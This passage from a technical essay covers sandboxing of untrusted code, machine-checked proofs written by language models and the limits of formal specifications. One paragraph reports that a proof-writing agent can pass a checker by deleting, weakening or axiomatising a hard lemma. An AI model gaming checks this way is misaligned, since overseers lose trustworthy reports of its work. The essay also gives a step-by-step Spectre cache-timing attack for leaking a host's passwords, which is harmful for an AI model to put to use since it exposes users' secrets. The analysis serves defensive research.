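These two instructions are useless if the program can jump past them. Machine code often jumps to addresses it computes at run time, for example when a function returns. A malicious extension could compute the address of the write instruction and jump straight to it, leaving 0x7F123456 unchanged.

Wahbe and colleagues prevent this by reserving a register for the forced address. Only the added instructions may change it, and every risky write must use it. If the program jumps straight to the write, the register still holds a safe address from earlier. If it jumps to the OR instruction, the register already starts with the right digits, so the OR changes nothing.

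Jumps out of the region are just as dangerous, because the extension could land in the middle of the host's code, perhaps just after the check on whether the caller may delete a file. The method therefore forces the destination of each computed jump into the region as well. It also keeps code and data in separate regions so that the extension can't write new instructions and run them unchecked. The extension can leave the sandbox only through a table of approved entry points, which it can't modify. Trusted code behind that table handles requests to open or delete files.

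Intel's x86 processors cause a further problem because their instructions vary in length. The five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 put the number 32,973 in a register. A processor that starts one byte later reads CD 80, which calls the operating system directly on 32-bit Linux. McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, adapted fault isolation to these processors by dividing the code into short chunks of equal length. No instruction may cross a chunk boundary, and computed jumps may land only at the start of a chunk.

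### Checking the code at load time

The producer's compiler can add the extra instructions, and the consumer doesn't have to trust that compiler. When the code arrives, a verifier on the consumer's machine rejects it if any risky write or jump doesn't use a reserved register, or if any change to a reserved register could leave an unsafe address in it. This resembles proof-carrying code, except that the verifier checks the added instructions instead of a separate proof.

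Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a recent system for 64-bit ARM processors, has a particularly simple verifier (Yedidia, 2024). LFI gives each program a region of 4 gibibytes (2^32 bytes) whose starting address ends in 32 zero bits. One instruction can then take the last 32 bits of any address and add them to the start of the region. With a region at 0x500000000, the address 0x7F0012345678 becomes 0x512345678. Many loads and stores can do this addition as part of the memory access, with no extra overhead.

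In the basic scheme the verifier enforces three rules:

- No instruction changes x21, the register that holds the start of the region.
- Only the special addition may change x18, the register for forced addresses.
- Loads, stores and computed jumps must use x18 or another form that is always safe.

The verifier also rejects every instruction not on a list of safe ones, including direct requests to the operating system. ARM's 64-bit instructions are all four bytes long, so a program can't hide one inside another. The verifier reads each instruction once and, unlike the eBPF verifier, doesn't follow paths through the program. Its core is 300 lines long, though it also relies on a much larger disassembler, a program that decodes machine code. It checks about 34 megabytes a second on a laptop, so even very large programs take little time.

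### What the checks cost

In 1993, Wahbe and colleagues found that confining writes and jumps slowed a collection of C programs by an average of 4.3 per cent. When they confined reads too, the slowdown rose to 21.8 per cent on one machine and 17.6 per cent on the other. They were mainly concerned with faulty extensions that corrupt data, so they could often leave reads unconfined. An agent's owner usually can't, because the host's memory may contain passwords.

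Google's Native Client later used the technique to run add-ons from websites in the Chrome browser. *Native Client*, an article by its developers, set the goal of giving web applications the speed of ordinary programs without giving up safety. Yedidia puts Native Client's overhead at roughly 5 to 7 per cent. Padding the code so that instructions stayed within their chunks made programs 62 per cent larger on 64-bit x86 processors. Google eventually dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, which every major browser supported.

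LFI has about the same cost as Native Client but can hold some 65,000 sandboxes in a single process. Yedidia compared it with several WebAssembly engines on seven standard test programs:

| System | Slowdown on an Apple M1 | Slowdown on a Google Cloud server |
|---|---|---|
| LFI | 6.4% | 7.3% |
| wasm2c, modified for speed | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| WAMR | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| wasm2c | 37.5% | 40.7% |
| Wasmtime | 67.1% | 47.0% |

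Yedidia both designed LFI and ran the tests. He used only seven programs because the other seven in his collection wouldn't compile to WebAssembly. LFI's slowdown varied between programs, reaching 17 per cent on the M1 in the worst case. Even Wasmtime's slowdown would hardly matter for a converter that runs for a few seconds.

A bigger difference is what the consumer has to trust. A WebAssembly engine validates the bytecode and then compiles it, so a compiler bug can break the guarantees that validation established. WAMR and wasm2c rely on compilers such as LLVM, which has more than two million lines of code and hundreds of known bugs that produce wrong machine code. Wasmtime's compiler, Cranelift, has about 200,000 lines. LFI checks the compiled machine code, so compiler bugs can't break the isolation.

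However, LFI needs a separate version of each program for each type of processor, while the same WebAssembly module can run on both 64-bit ARM and x86. According to LLVM's documentation, LLVM can now produce LFI code for 64-bit ARM, but for x86 it doesn't yet confine memory accesses or jumps.

### Verifying the enforcement tools

Even a small verifier can contain a mistake that lets unsafe code through. In 2012, Morrisett and colleagues wrote RockSalt, a replacement for Native Client's verifier for 32-bit x86 processors. They described a large part of the x86 instruction set in Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and proved that any code RockSalt accepts stays inside its sandbox. RockSalt was also smaller and faster than Google's verifier.

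Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, did something similar for LFI with hardly any handwritten proof. Earlier versions of LFI had contained soundness bugs because some instructions on the safe list changed registers in ways its developers hadn't expected. To rule out any more, they wrote an invariant of about 20 lines, which requires, for example, that x21 holds the start of the region and that x18 is inside the region or close to it. They then had to establish two things for every allowed instruction, whenever the invariant holds beforehand:

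1. The instruction can't successfully read, write or run anything outside the region.
2. Afterwards, either the program has stopped or the invariant still holds.

If both conditions hold for each allowed instruction, then by induction no sequence of allowed instructions can escape. A four-byte instruction has 2^32 possible forms, or about 4.3 billion. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the LFI verifier on all of them, and for each one it accepted, a solver searched for a starting state that would break either condition. This took about 20 hours for each of LFI's two memory layouts on a 160-core computer.

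The invariant includes "close to it" because some instructions read memory at the stack pointer and then move the pointer, which can leave it just outside the region. The next such instruction would then access unused memory and stop the program, so repeating them can't move the pointer as far as the host's data.

The search found gaps in LFI's written specification but no bugs in the verifier. This result depends on a formal description of the processor. The researchers removed some of the description's code for atomic operations (those that other programs can't interrupt) because it crashed their tools. The result also doesn't cover leaks through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they're needed. LFI's runtime, which sets up the memory and handles requests to open files, is trusted but unverified.

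Errors are common in such runtimes. Kolosick and colleagues (2022) note in *Isolation without Taxation* that Firefox confines third-party libraries with software fault isolation, and that the cloud companies Fastly and Cloudflare use the same technique to run different customers' programs side by side. Almost all such systems save, clear and restore the processor's registers each time execution enters or leaves the sandbox, and the code that does this is slow and easy to get wrong.

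Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the need to trust WebAssembly compilers. Like LFI's verifier, VeriWasm (2021) checks machine code, in this case the x86 code that a Cranelift-based compiler produces. But it has to recognise the patterns that Cranelift uses, so, as Yedidia points out, it is slower and more complicated than LFI's verifier, and nobody has made the approach work for LLVM. In 2022, a group at Carnegie Mellon University instead built vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output stays in the sandbox. Conrad Watt studied the language itself, translating the draft specification into Isabelle in 2018 and finding errors in it while proving that valid programs behave as specified.

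### The Wasmtime bugs of April 2026

In April 2026 Wasmtime's maintainers published fixes for 12 security flaws, three times as many as in all of 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the developers found 11 of them in three weeks with the help of language models. Two of the flaws were critical and could let a module reach memory outside its sandbox. One was in Winch, Wasmtime's newer compiler, and the other in Cranelift's code for 64-bit ARM processors.

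According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), the Cranelift compiler could compute the same address in two ways, so the machine code checked one address and then accessed another. The WebAssembly module was valid, and the compiler introduced the fault during translation. A verifier for the finished machine code could in principle have caught it, but VeriWasm couldn't have because it was made for x86.

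Researchers had verified the relevant Cranelift rules before a change in version 32 introduced the bug, but nobody had updated the formal model to match that change. When the developers updated it, the verification tool flagged the same bug that the language models had found. They now plan to run the proofs automatically on every change to these rules. The Bytecode Alliance also admits that it had no continuous random testing of either compiler on ARM, though it doesn't know whether such tests would have found the bugs. Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86, which most production systems have used and which has had the most scrutiny.

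Few agents rely on WebAssembly so far. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists 22 agent sandboxes, and only one, Capsule, uses WebAssembly as its means of isolation. This is probably because coding agents run compilers, package installers and shell scripts that start one another freely, and most of these programs expect a complete operating system.

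## Who writes the proofs: human effort and language models

WebAssembly and similar formats need no separate proof because they enforce only basic policies. For a richer policy, such as one limiting which files a program may open, someone has to write a proof. For decades, writing one took experts years. Language models can now write many such proofs for less than a dollar each, once someone has stated exactly what to prove.

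### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

Checking a proof takes a single pass through its steps. Whoever writes the proof has to choose those steps, and a bad choice may cause no trouble until much later. With ten possible moves at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences, and most of them do not produce a proof. A real project offers far more than ten moves, because each step can use any of thousands of lemmas (statements already proved).

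*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for the proof of a basic fact about adding signed numbers. A language model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2 per cent led to a position equivalent to one the search had already reached. Of the remaining positions, 52.3 per cent had a counterexample, so no proof could be completed from them. Automatic tools can discard both kinds, but more than 2,000 steps are still left to explore.

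A proof's author has to invent the loop invariants and intermediate lemmas, which can't be chosen from a fixed list of proof steps. The author may not discover that an invariant is too weak until much of the proof depends on it.

### The human cost of seL4 and CompCert

People write large proofs with a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Coq (now called Rocq), which after each command shows them what they still have to prove.

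seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, and its developers used Isabelle to prove that its C code does what an exact specification requires. He and colleagues put the effort at about 20 person-years. The developers wrote more than 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C, although the simplest version of the specification has only about 3,000 lines. For CertiKOS, another verified kernel, Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *PROMISE*, give nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of kernel code.

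CompCert is a C compiler with a Coq proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler accounted for 14 per cent of those lines and the correctness proof for 76 per cent.

Such a proof covers only one version of the program. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified seL4, reported in 2009 how much work later changes had taken. Designing and writing a system call that combined several existing ones took a day, and adjusting the proof took less than a week. Adding a new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort, because the change broke assumptions about permissions that proofs throughout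 the kernel relied on. Few producers who release a new version every month could put that much work into re-verification.

### How an agent writes a proof

A language-model agent can use a proof assistant much as a person does. It proposes some steps and runs the assistant, which either accepts them or returns an error and the remaining goal. After an error, the agent repairs the proof and tries again.

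*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a loop over an array. The agent may assume that every element from position 1 through i − 1 fits in a signed 32-bit integer, and that element i does too. It has to prove the same for element j, where 1 ≤ j ≤ i.

1. The agent applies the first fact to element j. The assistant now requires a proof that j is less than i, and the attempt fails because j could equal i.
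2. The agent goes back and splits the proof into two cases, j < i and j = i.
3. The first fact settles the case j < i.
4. In the case j = i, the agent tries the second fact, but the assistant doesn't recognise it as the goal. The fact uses a defined term, "is a signed 32-bit integer", while the goal spells out the limits.
5. The agent looks up the definition and finds that the number must be below 2,147,483,648. The goal requires at most 2,147,483,647, which is the same thing for whole numbers, so the assistant's arithmetic procedure can finish the proof.

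An earlier agent, AutoRocq, found the same two cases but used up its budget on the second. It also helps to keep the good part of a failed proof. Afonso and colleagues' agent proved 120 of 200 test lemmas when it did this, and 81 when it had to start again after every error.

Language models make many errors when writing proofs. He and colleagues examined 7.77 million steps that their model tried on theorems it failed to prove. The proof assistant returned an error for 69.8 per cent of them, and about three-fifths of the errors came from citing a lemma, method or constant that wasn't available. These errors wasted computing time but couldn't produce a false proof, because the assistant checks every step. A consumer who checks the finished proof therefore doesn't need to trust the model that wrote it.

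The checker can't ensure that an agent proves the intended theorem. An agent allowed to edit the whole file can delete a hard lemma, weaken it, or declare it an axiom, and the file will still pass. Researchers therefore have to check separately that the original statement is still there. Proof-carrying code prevents this because the consumer computes the formula to be proved, but a valid proof is still of little use if the specification is wrong or too weak.

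### 4,257 lemmas about concurrent programs

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) presents Aria, the system with the most complete result so far, built around Claude Code and the model Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested it on Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, in which several threads read and change the same memory. Experts can spend hours or days on a single Iris lemma because the proof must cover every order in which the threads might act.

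Kan and colleagues took all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules whose published proofs ended in the usual way. They removed the proofs, kept the statements, and ran the agent without access to the internet or the project's history. After each attempt, Aria checked the file with Coq and returned the failing line, the error and the remaining goal. It stopped any step that ran for more than 300 seconds and allowed up to 30 repairs per lemma. It rejected files in which the agent had altered the lemma, dropped it or left it unproved.

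Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas. It succeeded at the first attempt on 79.2 per cent, and no lemma needed more than 28 repairs. The proofs took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma on average, though the slowest took 4.7 hours. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas that Kan and colleagues selected from RustBelt. RustBelt is a project that uses Iris to show that parts of Rust's standard library are safe to use even though they contain code the Rust compiler can't check.

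People had already written all the lemma statements and chosen their order and the definitions, so much of the planning was done. The published proofs may well have been in the model's training data, since Iris has been public for about a decade. Kan and colleagues reply that Aria's proofs differ from the published ones, apart from trivial one-line cases. This is evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could have learned the idea of a proof and written it out differently.

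A smaller test reduces this worry. Volunteers are rewriting Iris for Lean, and Aria proved all 72 lemmas in three files that they hadn't reached. There were no Lean proofs of these lemmas to memorise, although Coq versions existed. Aria proved 90.3 per cent of the Lean lemmas at the first attempt, compared with 75.5 per cent of those in the corresponding Coq files, which divide the material into fewer, larger lemmas. How people divide the material into lemmas therefore seems to affect how easily a model can prove it.

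### The seL4 benchmark

He and colleagues presented their seL4 results at the OSDI conference in July 2026. They used a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, and trained it on 26,081 seL4 theorems by showing it each position in a proof and the step a person took next. To prove a new theorem, the model proposes 128 steps for a position. Isabelle tries them, other tools discard duplicates and positions with counterexamples, and the search continues from the positions the model rates most likely to succeed. If the search fails, a conventional prover, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the most promising attempts.

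The system proved 2,167 theorems, 77.6 per cent of the still-valid theorems in the test sets. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3 per cent. However, many seL4 theorems have very short proofs, and the success rate fell to around 20 per cent for the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceeded ten lines. The human proofs that the system could replace made up only 36.2 per cent of the total lines of human proof.

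Here too, people had supplied every theorem and the surrounding library. The model had been trained on thousands of other seL4 proofs, and the test proofs were public, so its original training data may have included them. The generated proofs, especially the long ones, shared little text with the human ones. The system still proved 69.8 per cent of the theorems in a harder test, which used parts of the project that He and colleagues had kept out of their own training set.

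These results can't be compared directly with Aria's because the model, project and proof assistant all differ. But He and colleagues suggest that a frontier model might plan long proofs better than their small one, and Aria's record on Iris makes that plausible.

### Whole repositories and real software issues

The benchmark *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the situation of someone producing a new program, who doesn't start with a list of lemmas that experts know to be provable. It contains 43 software projects in Lean, each with several modules. An agent receives the data types, the type of each function and a set of specifications, such as "a newly created account has a balance of zero". The agent must then write the functions and prove that they meet every specification.

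The best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 projects but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. Agents sometimes made a proof easier by writing a simpler function that still met the specification, which a producer could reasonably do too. But in harder projects, their changes broke proofs in other modules. They also tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of first building a library of useful lemmas, which Aria already had in Iris.

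Models helped draft and translate Vero's 2,705 specifications, and people reviewed each one. No Lean proofs for the projects were publicly available, so the agents couldn't have memorised any. But 13 projects came from software already verified in other languages, and the models may have seen those proofs.

SWE-Proof covers more ordinary programming. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, took 500 reported issues in real Python projects and had a model write a formal specification of the correct behaviour for each, using the known fix and the tests as a guide. They screened the specifications with automatic checks and with other models that tried to find faults. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the issues under several conditions:

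| What the agent received | Issues fixed, according to hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| The same, with instructions to write its own specification and verify its work | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue, the code and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The issue, the code and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. Given a correct specification, the agent also produced a verified version of the fix in about 94 per cent of cases, so writing the proof was rarely the obstacle. Writing a correct specification was harder. Only 56 per cent of the specifications the model wrote from the issue alone passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they left out part of the required behaviour.

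The issues and their fixes were public, so the model may have learned some of them in training, which would inflate the 85 per cent. Ma and colleagues created the formal specifications and proofs themselves, so the model is unlikely to have seen those. The tasks were also small, with an average fix of 14 lines. For most of the results, the proof was about a translation of the fix into another language and relied on assumptions about the functions the code called. Other models judged whether the translation matched the Python code, so a consumer who ran the Python would have no proof about that code.

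### What a proof costs now

*ProofCoder* gives the most useful prices for a producer, because a tool computed its lemmas from annotated C programs, much as Necula and Lee's generator computes a verification condition. Afonso and colleagues chose 200 of the most complicated lemmas from one collection and another 80 about Linux kernel code. The figures below are for the version of their agent that writes several steps at a time.

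| Lemmas | Model | Proved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C programs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | $0.352 |
| C programs | GPT-6 Sol | 60.0% | $0.084 |
| Linux kernel code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | $0.970 |
| Linux kernel code | GPT-6 Sol | 60.0% | $0.182 |

If these averages include failed attempts, GPT-6 Sol's successful proofs cost about 14 cents each for the C programs and 30 cents each for the kernel. People had written the annotations, including the loop invariants. Reference proofs generally didn't exist, so memorisation is unlikely. Nobody knows how many of the unproved lemmas are false. The agent did best on lemmas stating that a calculation can't overflow, proving 25 of 30. It proved only about half of those about loop invariants.

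Suppose a small C library has 50 such lemmas left after conventional solvers have proved the easy ones. Trying them all would cost about $4, but at a 60 per cent success rate 20 would remain, and a proof with 20 gaps doesn't establish that the library is safe. The producer could pay an expert to fill the gaps or rewrite the code so that it is easier to verify. It could also insert a run-time check wherever a proof is missing, as Touchstone did with array accesses, though this would make the code slightly slower.

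The proof search developed by He and colleagues costs about $4.10 per theorem, by their estimate, when it uses commercial models such as GPT-4o. Running it on all 29,125 theorems in their seL4 dataset would cost about $120,000, far less than 20 years of an expert's salary. But the best version they tested using a commercial model without additional training proved only 52 per cent of a sample, and the estimate doesn't include writing the specification or choosing the lemmas. Maintenance costs are also uncertain. A model might replace a broken proof for a few cents, but a change like seL4's single-use permissions would also require new invariants and lemmas.

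For policies about files or memory, the consumer can write the specification once and apply it to every program. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) explored this idea early in *Vision Paper* with "proof-carrying code completions". The user picks a safety property from a list, such as a ban on file names that lead outside a folder. The system turns this property into a condition on each dangerous function. The language model must then write code that satisfies the condition at every call to those functions, using Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier.

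In Kamran and colleagues' one case study, GPT-4 wrote a verified function that joins a folder name and a file name. It succeeded on the first attempt, for about 11 cents. An ordinary Python version by the same model would have accepted "../../etc/passwd", which leads outside the folder. However, the example was tiny, and the researchers wrote the formal conditions by hand. GPT-4 met those conditions partly by requiring callers to supply a safe file name, so the rest of the program would still have to check the name.

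Proofs that a program computes the right answer require more human work. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to verify 37 algorithms, mostly about graphs, in more than 74,000 lines of Dafny. A model drafted each specification. A person reviewed it, locked it against changes, supervised the proof and sometimes suggested a new approach. Many proofs took between a few hours and a few days. The algorithms were already published, and the models may have seen earlier proofs of some, but Wesselink and colleagues know of no previous machine-checked proof for two of them.

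Dafny also moves some of the work back to the consumer, who would have to rerun and trust Z3, the large solver Dafny uses to confirm each condition. The largest of the 37 programs took almost four minutes to verify on six processor cores. To check a proof in Coq or Lean, the consumer needs only a small checker.

At these prices, a company that maintains a widely used file parser, compression library or packet filter could afford to prove that the code stays within its memory and uses only permitted files. Such programs are small, change slowly and have many users to share the cost. The company could also prove that its code computes the right answer if it has someone who can review a formal specification. Someone who writes a typical agent skill is much further from being able to prove such things, even if the model's fees come to only a few dollars, because the script is often in Python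 and depends on large libraries that nobody has specified, and the skill's written instructions aren't a program.

Low prices also let the consumer attempt the proof without the producer's help, as long as it has the source code. An agent that downloads a small C library could add annotations, compute the lemmas its own policy requires and pay a few dollars for a model to try to prove them. If the model fails, the agent can't tell whether the library is unsafe or the model missed a proof.

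## What a valid proof does not guarantee

If the model finds a proof, the agent knows that one formula is true. Whether the library is safe to run also depends on the safety policy behind the formula and on the descriptions of how the surrounding software and the processor behave. A mistake in any of these can leave the agent with a valid proof and a harmful program, and researchers have documented cases of each kind of mistake.

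### Converters that obey the policy and steal

The invoice converter's policy forbids network connections and limits writing to the output folder, but it doesn't cover what the converter writes there. A dishonest producer could write a converter that adds 4 per cent to every invoice from a supplier owned by a friend. The spreadsheet would then show €2,600 for a €2,500 invoice, and the agent would pay the higher amount.

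This converter reads the same files as an honest one and writes to the same places, so the two produce the same sequence of events. A policy that mentions only those events must accept both or reject both. A producer who can prove the honest version safe can prove this one safe with almost no extra work.

The owner can add requirements about the amounts, but a producer who knows them can work round each one:

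| Added requirement | A dishonest converter that meets it |
|---|---|
| Every amount is greater than zero | Adds 4 per cent, as before |
| The amounts for each invoice add up to the total in the spreadsheet | Adds 4 per cent to the total as well |
| The total in the spreadsheet matches the one printed on the invoice | Leaves the amounts alone and changes the bank account number |

The third requirement would at least protect the amount the agent pays. But somebody has to decide, for example, whether "1.250" means one and a quarter or, as on a German invoice, one thousand two hundred and fifty. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes proofs for individual agent actions, with the same caveat that a certificate doesn't show that the specification is right.

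Experts also leave requirements out of specifications. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. In one, IronFleet, several servers keep copies of the same data. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and the servers should carry it out only once. IronFleet's servers did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a counter running on IronFleet to reach any value after a single operation.

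IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they thought the application could discard duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Someone who had read only that IronFleet was verified could have built a payment service on it that paid an invoice twice.

### Specifications written by language models

Most owners can't write a formal specification, so they may ask a language model to write one. Ma and colleagues found that models often leave out part of the required behaviour. In one software issue they used, Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, cut off part of a histogram because it miscalculated the chart's limits. Their specification for the fix requires a rectangle that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its sides. If a model wrote only the first requirement, the specification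 would look reasonable, but a program that returned a rectangle a thousand times too large would satisfy it.

A vacuous specification is one that every program satisfies. A specification can be vacuous because its rule applies only under a condition that is never true, such as "if the amount is both positive and negative, the row is correct". People wrote one for Chapar, another of the systems in Fonseca and colleagues' study, in a sample program for sharing photos. The program fetched a post and, if the post read "Uploaded", fetched the photo. It should then have checked that the photo was there, but it checked that the post wasn't empty. That check could never fail, because the program had already established that the post read "Uploaded".

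Ma and colleagues found that even when the model's fix passed the hidden tests, the accompanying specification failed their audit 51 per cent of the time. When the fix failed the tests, 92 per cent of specifications failed the audit. (Together, these rates imply that fewer than half of the specifications passed, so they can't describe the same set as the overall pass rate of 56 per cent in the previous section.) Results were similar on VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, where the best model at the time wrote an adequate specification for about half of the tasks.

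If one model writes both the specification and the code, it can misread the request and put the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed. This may be why the agent in Ma and colleagues' experiment did not fix more issues when it had to write a specification and verify its work. Ordinary tests also miss mistakes. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still failed on some input.

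### How to test a specification

A specification should reject programs known to be wrong. Ma and colleagues checked each of their specifications against the original faulty code and discarded any that accepted it. They then changed the correct program one operator at a time and tried to verify each variant. A variant that passes may reveal behaviour that the specification leaves open. Fonseca and colleagues built a similar tool that disables pieces of a program at random. It rediscovered IronFleet's omission, but needed an average of 18 attempts for one function and 8,015 for another.

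When this method is applied to the converter, a variant that writes €2,600 instead of €2,500 passes the file policy, so the owner can see at once that the policy doesn't cover amounts.

Several other tests look for different faults:

- Verify a second correct program that works differently. If it fails, the specification is too strict.
- Find at least one realistic input that meets all the specification's conditions. If there isn't one, the specification is vacuous.
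- Prove a consequence of the specification that ought to be false, as Fonseca and colleagues did with the counter.
- Run the real library functions on many inputs to test what the specification assumes about them. Ma and colleagues rejected an assumption after a single counterexample.

The last test matters because false assumptions can contradict each other, which does as much damage as an unsound rule in a proof checker.

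Ma and colleagues could compare their specifications with a known fix and human-written tests. An agent that has just downloaded an unfamiliar skill has neither. It can at most show the owner a few programs that the policy would allow and ask whether they are acceptable. This could be enough for a policy about files and connections, since the owner has to review the policy only once.

### What the proof assumes about other software

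A verified program still has to read files, receive messages and run on an operating system, and its proof relies on a description of how they behave. Most of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found came from errors at this boundary:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications, including the sample program's check | 2 |
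| The verified protocols, by which the servers agree on their data | 0 |

Eight of the eleven bugs were in a system called Verdi. Its connecting code used line breaks to separate commands but didn't distinguish them from line breaks inside a client's text, so a client could hide extra commands in an ordinary request. If a temporary memory shortage prevented a server from opening its saved data after a restart, the server treated the data as nonexistent and answered as if the earlier operations had never happened. In another case, the proof assumed unlimited memory, but the verified code itself crashed when it ran out of stack memory while building a list of more than 500,000 entries.

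The bugs in the verification tools were simpler and potentially worse. IronFleet's download mixed 32-bit and 64-bit files, which made the theorem prover crash. The tool that ran the prover stopped reading its output too early, so it missed the crash message and reported that every program had passed, even one that asserted something false. These bugs were in the scripts and error handling around the prover, which people tend to review less carefully, whereas the faults in BCF's proof checker were in the proof rules themselves.

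The zero in the last row is good evidence that proofs work for the part they cover. Such protocols are hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in one year of reports from four widely used systems without proofs. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because those four systems are much larger and have far more users to report faults.

Tests of CompCert, the verified C compiler, showed the same pattern. Researchers at the University of Utah built Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with different compilers and compared the results. In 2011 they reported 325 bugs across 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 of the bugs to CompCert.

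Six of CompCert's bugs silently produced wrong machine code, and all six were in the unverified stage that prepares the source code for the rest of the compiler. One affected a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1. The test should be true, but the code CompCert produced treated the numbers as unsigned, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the test false. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction, but the assembler, which runs next, caught the mistake. The remaining bugs caused crashes.

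Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, though it found some in those stages of every other compiler tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the first stage. By early 2011, the new version was the only compiler tested that Csmith couldn't get to produce wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

More recent projects sometimes publish their assumptions with the proof. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes work by the company Runtime Verification on Binder, the part of Android that carries messages between apps and the system. A malformed message must not crash the kernel. The proof shows that, for every possible sequence of bytes, the message decoder returns either a valid object or an error. Klaus notes that the proof covers only the decoder, takes one fact about the sizes of data types as an axiom, and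 applies to a slightly rewritten version of the code, because the translation tool couldn't handle one construct in the original. Binder's maintainer had also asked for a proof that the driver cleans up exactly what it set up, which has not been done yet.

### When the processor breaks the model

Even if all the software behaves as described, the processor may not. Fetching data from memory takes much longer than a calculation, so when a fast processor reaches a branch, it guesses which way to go and runs ahead instead of waiting to find out. This is called speculative execution, and the proof about LFI's verifier left it out. If the guess was wrong, the processor restores its registers and takes the other path, but the wrong guess still leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that designers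 had assumed wrong guesses were harmless because the processor recovered from them in this way.

Suppose a host loads a plug-in into its own process, the region of memory in which the host itself runs. The plug-in contains a routine that takes a position i and checks that i is within an array. If so, it reads the byte there and uses that byte to choose one of 256 entries in a table. The attack then goes like this:

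1. The plug-in calls the routine many times with valid positions, so the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
2. It calls the routine with a position far outside the array, where the host keeps a password.
3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed, reads a byte of the password, say 83, and fetches entry 83 of the table into the cache.
4. The check fails. The processor discards the results, but entry 83 stays in the cache.
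5. The plug-in measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries. Entry 83 is the fastest, so the byte was 83.

This is a side channel, a way to learn secret data from timing or another physical effect of a computation. A proof that the routine never reads outside its array would still be valid. Necula and Lee's model of a processor, for example, includes registers and memory but no cache or discarded guesses, so the forbidden read never happens in it.

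Withholding precise clocks from the plug-in only slows the attack. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which data from the fastest cache arrives after 3 processor cycles and data from the next one after 12. At three billion cycles a second, the difference is 3 billionths of a second. A typical programming-language clock ticks every millionth of a second, but an attacker who repeats the measurement 334 times accumulates a difference of more than one tick.

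Mcilroy and colleagues worked on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Google's Chrome browser. Their test attacks extracted more than 10 bytes a second from JavaScript with a coarse clock, and more than a kilobyte a second from C++ with a precise one. They then tried several defences and measured them on a set of JavaScript test programs:

| Defence | Running time (no defence = 1) |
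|---|---|
| Add an instruction at every branch that makes the processor wait | 2.8 |
| Replace jumps to computed addresses with a sequence the processor can't mispredict in the same way | 1.52 |
| Force addresses to a harmless value after a wrong guess | 1.19 |
| Force only array positions to a harmless value | 1.10 |

None of these defences stops every form of the attack. In one form, the processor guesses that a read doesn't depend on an earlier write and uses an out-of-date value. Mcilroy and colleagues found no effective software defence against it. The defences were also fragile. An engineer improving V8's compiler unintentionally removed some of them because the added calculations looked redundant.

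"Spectre Is Here to Stay" (2019) concluded that a programming language's own rules can't keep secrets from untrusted code in the same process, and Chrome moved code from different websites into separate processes. Processor makers have added protections since 2019, but researchers have kept finding new Spectre variants, so the paper's conclusion is still a sensible default assumption.

However, the attack can only read memory, because the processor discards anything written on a wrong guess. A proof that a plug-in never overwrites the host's memory is therefore still useful. The danger for an agent's owner is a plug-in that shares a process with the agent's passwords or access keys. Forbidding the plug-in to use the network doesn't fully remove this danger, since it could hide a stolen key in an output file that the agent later sends to someone.

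### How far proofs can reach

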